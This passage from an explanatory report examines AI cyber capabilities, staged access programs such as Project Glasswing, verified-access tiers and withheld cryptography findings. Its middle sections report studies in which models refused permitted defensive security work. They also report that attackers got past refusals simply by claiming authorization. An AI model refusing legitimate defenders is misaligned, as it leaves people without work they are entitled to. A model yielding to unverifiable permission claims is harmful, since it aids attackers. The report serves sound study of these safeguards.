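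The National Academies also expect attackers to gain first, and think defenders may gain later because they can see their own systems. The experiments with alias2-mini give this some support, since on the simpler networks control of the machines made up for the model's weakness as an attacker. On the company network, this control was not enough because the model responded badly to what it saw. The longer-term advantage therefore depends on whether defenders' agents become reliable enough to act quickly without supervision, which is harder to test than whether they can spot an intruder.

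None of these tests required an attacker to stay hidden among real employees while a defender kept a full-sized business running. AISI said in April that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response, which Zero Energy did not yet have. Tests on such a range could show whether a successful intrusion still costs about $168 when defenders can notice a mistake and end the attack.

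## Giving defenders access before attackers

Developers can help defenders by giving them a powerful model before attackers have one. They can release the model only to selected organizations at first, or release it to everyone with safeguards that block harmful requests. Anyone who finds a weakness can also delay publishing the details until others have had time to fix it. These methods give defenders more time, which helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers get similar tools or make the same discovery.

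### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a program that gives access to Claude Mythos Preview to organizations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: six large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom), three companies that sell security or networking products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

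Partners agreed to use the model for defense, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws or staging break-ins on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

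By June 2, the early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards first. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

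A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a similar model to the public. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as one model sold as two products. Claude Fable 5, the public version, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted defenders. The split let Anthropic sell the model for ordinary work while holding back its hacking ability. Both versions cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview.

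### How long the head start lasts

Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Partners that were using Mythos Preview before the announcement had a head start of more than nine weeks, while those that joined in June had one week at most. But attackers could get Mythos Preview's hacking ability from Fable 5 only if they got past its safeguards. The more important deadline is when attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards, such as an open-weight model running on their own machines.

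| Event that could end the head start | Time after April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Leading models reach Mythos Preview's level, by Epoch AI's trend | About 7 months (3 to 13) |
| Many other companies have such models, by Anthropic's forecast in June | About 8 to 14 months |

Neither of the longer estimates measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on security tasks, and good evidence on that lag is scarce. Anthropic discovered that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. But these tasks were too easy to show how far apart the models are, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

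Public warnings are no more precise. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, that the timeline "is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare.

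The time defenders need is easier to estimate. The 10,000 flaws found by June come to about 200 for each of the roughly 50 early partners. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, and at that rate, fixing 200 would take 7 to 10 months. At its April 2026 rate, it would take two weeks. Users then have to install the fixes, which takes a median of 43 days, according to Verizon. A partner therefore needs about two months in all at Mozilla's April rate, or 8 to 11 months at its 2025 rate.

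By this estimate, the fastest partners could deal with their first 200 flaws in nine weeks, but slower ones would need most or all of the time in Anthropic's forecast. Organizations that joined in June started two months later. The estimate is optimistic, because partners keep finding flaws and half of users take longer than the median to install a fix. Anthropic thinks the work might take years. It now considers checking, reporting and patching flaws the bottleneck, and plans to shift its support toward those steps.

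### Safeguards that stop defenders too

Safeguards could extend defenders' head start with little downside if they stopped only attackers. Stopping only attackers is harder in cybersecurity than for chemical weapons, because fixing a flaw often involves the same dangerous step as exploiting it. A developer who hears about a flaw needs an input that triggers it, to confirm the flaw and test the patch. An attacker needs the same input to start building an exploit, and can ask for it in the same words. Anthropic treats searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, so Fable 5's classifiers block it, even though Anthropic asked its Glasswing partners to do this.

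*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate defenders. Its 2,390 requests came from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was for permitted defensive work, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

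The models most often refused to help with some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system's settings more secure and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Models refused defenders who said they had permission 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When Campbell and colleagues reworded those requests to leave out the claim of permission, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claim probably caused many of the refusals. They suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them too.

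The models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so the rates may be too high for current models. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten newer models on 1,290 security tasks, some of which involved writing a proof of concept to demonstrate that a flaw is real. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, the opposite of what a good safeguard would do. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the lower-risk proofs (6 of 157) and 12.8% of the higher-risk ones (35 of 273), which makes it easier for both defenders and attackers to use. The three open-weight models each refused at most ten of the tasks.

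Attackers can also get a model's help by claiming to have permission. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that in 400 test attacks, no model kept refusing when the instructions described the work as authorized. A model cannot check such a claim, so it cannot help the defenders who make it without also helping attackers who do the same.

### Checking the person as well as the request

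Verified-access programs are meant to solve this by checking who the user is before the conversation starts. OpenAI has one called Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30, 2026, the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. In September, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

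Anthropic's own program began in April and has had three levels since October. Glasswing members are moving to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes all three in detail.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
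| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

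These checks supply some of the information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. But Anthropic relies largely on an organization's word that it has permission for a particular test, and someone could steal a verified account. The company therefore limits how long login keys last and generally keeps records of use to look for abuse.

An honest researcher can get approved quickly. A writer for AppSec Santa describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

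### Large companies and small maintainers

The main criticism of selective access is that it favors organizations that are already well protected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that Mythos 5 widens the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity, because users need both approval and a large budget. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need these tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, at most 0.1% of that number.

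There are practical reasons to start with large suppliers, though. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it, including people who have never heard of the program. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small group of users is also easier to monitor, and each additional user increases the chance that an attacker gets access.

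Early access for partners doesn't help a small project whose code no partner examines. To help such projects, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations in April, and it now lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, a new fund will provide $35 million in credits to organizations that help maintainers secure their software.

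These measures address the complaint about access better than the one about capacity. Credits pay for the use of a model, but a volunteer who already has too many reports to read needs people to check and repair the code. The fund's focus on patching could help if the organizations that receive the credits also provide those people. The $4 million in cash can pay for such work directly, but is little to divide among the many projects that need help.

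Defenders who rely on a company's model can also lose it suddenly. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June also covered Mythos 5, and the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Two weeks later, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at the end of the month.

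Zhuo and colleagues make a more basic objection, that access controls stop working once similar models are widely available, which can happen if a model leaks or someone else builds an equivalent. They want defenders to have strong attacking agents of their own, and propose confining these agents to monitored cyber ranges and using the findings to train agents that only defend. This would prepare defenders for the time when attackers have similar models, but it would also create more attacking agents that someone could steal.

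### When publishing a weakness helps defenders

Researchers face a similar choice when they find a weakness, because publishing it informs attackers and defenders at once. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out conditions that determine which side benefits more.

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have learned of the weakness anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. It adds the most danger when attackers could exploit the weakness but could not have discovered it. Publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have known about the weakness and if it brings more people to work on a solution. An effective solution also has to exist, and defenders have to be able to spread it at a reasonable cost.

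Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers can find many flaws independently, and developers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a lock weakness described in a 2003 paper, which explained how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the lock system, which is expensive and has to be done building by building.

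They argue that misuse of AI is often closer to the case of the locks. A criminal who imitates an executive's voice exploits people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security more often than publishing computer security research will. The difference may have narrowed since 2020, because AI now finds software flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them.

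Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so they advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

A company can disclose security flaws in stages. When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it described some flaws that developers had already patched. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April.

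### The withheld cryptography findings

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a shortcut for one of these problems, it can threaten every program that uses an encryption method based on it, however carefully programmers wrote the code. Fixing this completely means replacing the encryption method.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but they have not named the affected methods or explained how the attacks work.

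They did say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These newer methods rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions mostly support withholding the attacks for now. A solution already exists, and defenders can adopt it without knowing how the attacks work, whereas a developer repairing a program needs to know where the flaw is. Adoption is also slow, and the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Publishing the attacks now could therefore expose many systems for years.

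The argument for secrecy weakens as other groups become able to make the same discovery. Two companies made it separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. The NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages. If adversaries later learn to read those messages, switching to a new encryption method will protect only messages sent after the switch.

Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner approved a payment, and the companies have not said whether this is affected. Naming the affected method would help its users set priorities, but it would also tell attackers where to look. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes building systems so that their owners can easily replace one method with another, a precaution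 that works in either case.

Outsiders can't check how serious the danger is, and the official notices of December 2 give different impressions. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while in another, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones who know about such flaws. The objection has some force because the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence and could benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about.

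Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it. It also argues that slowing research at a few American companies would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that defenders would learn of the weaknesses later. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic and OpenAI make the same argument in their statement.

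Publishing an attack on a cryptographic method is much less risky when few people use the method yet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little, and it helped cryptographers choose better standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the current switch to post-quantum methods is the ideal time for AI to get good at this work.

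Goldwasser's position implies that independent experts must eventually see the withheld findings, because the scrutiny that makes cryptography trustworthy depends on open research. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a date for protecting their own systems, but not for publishing the attacks.
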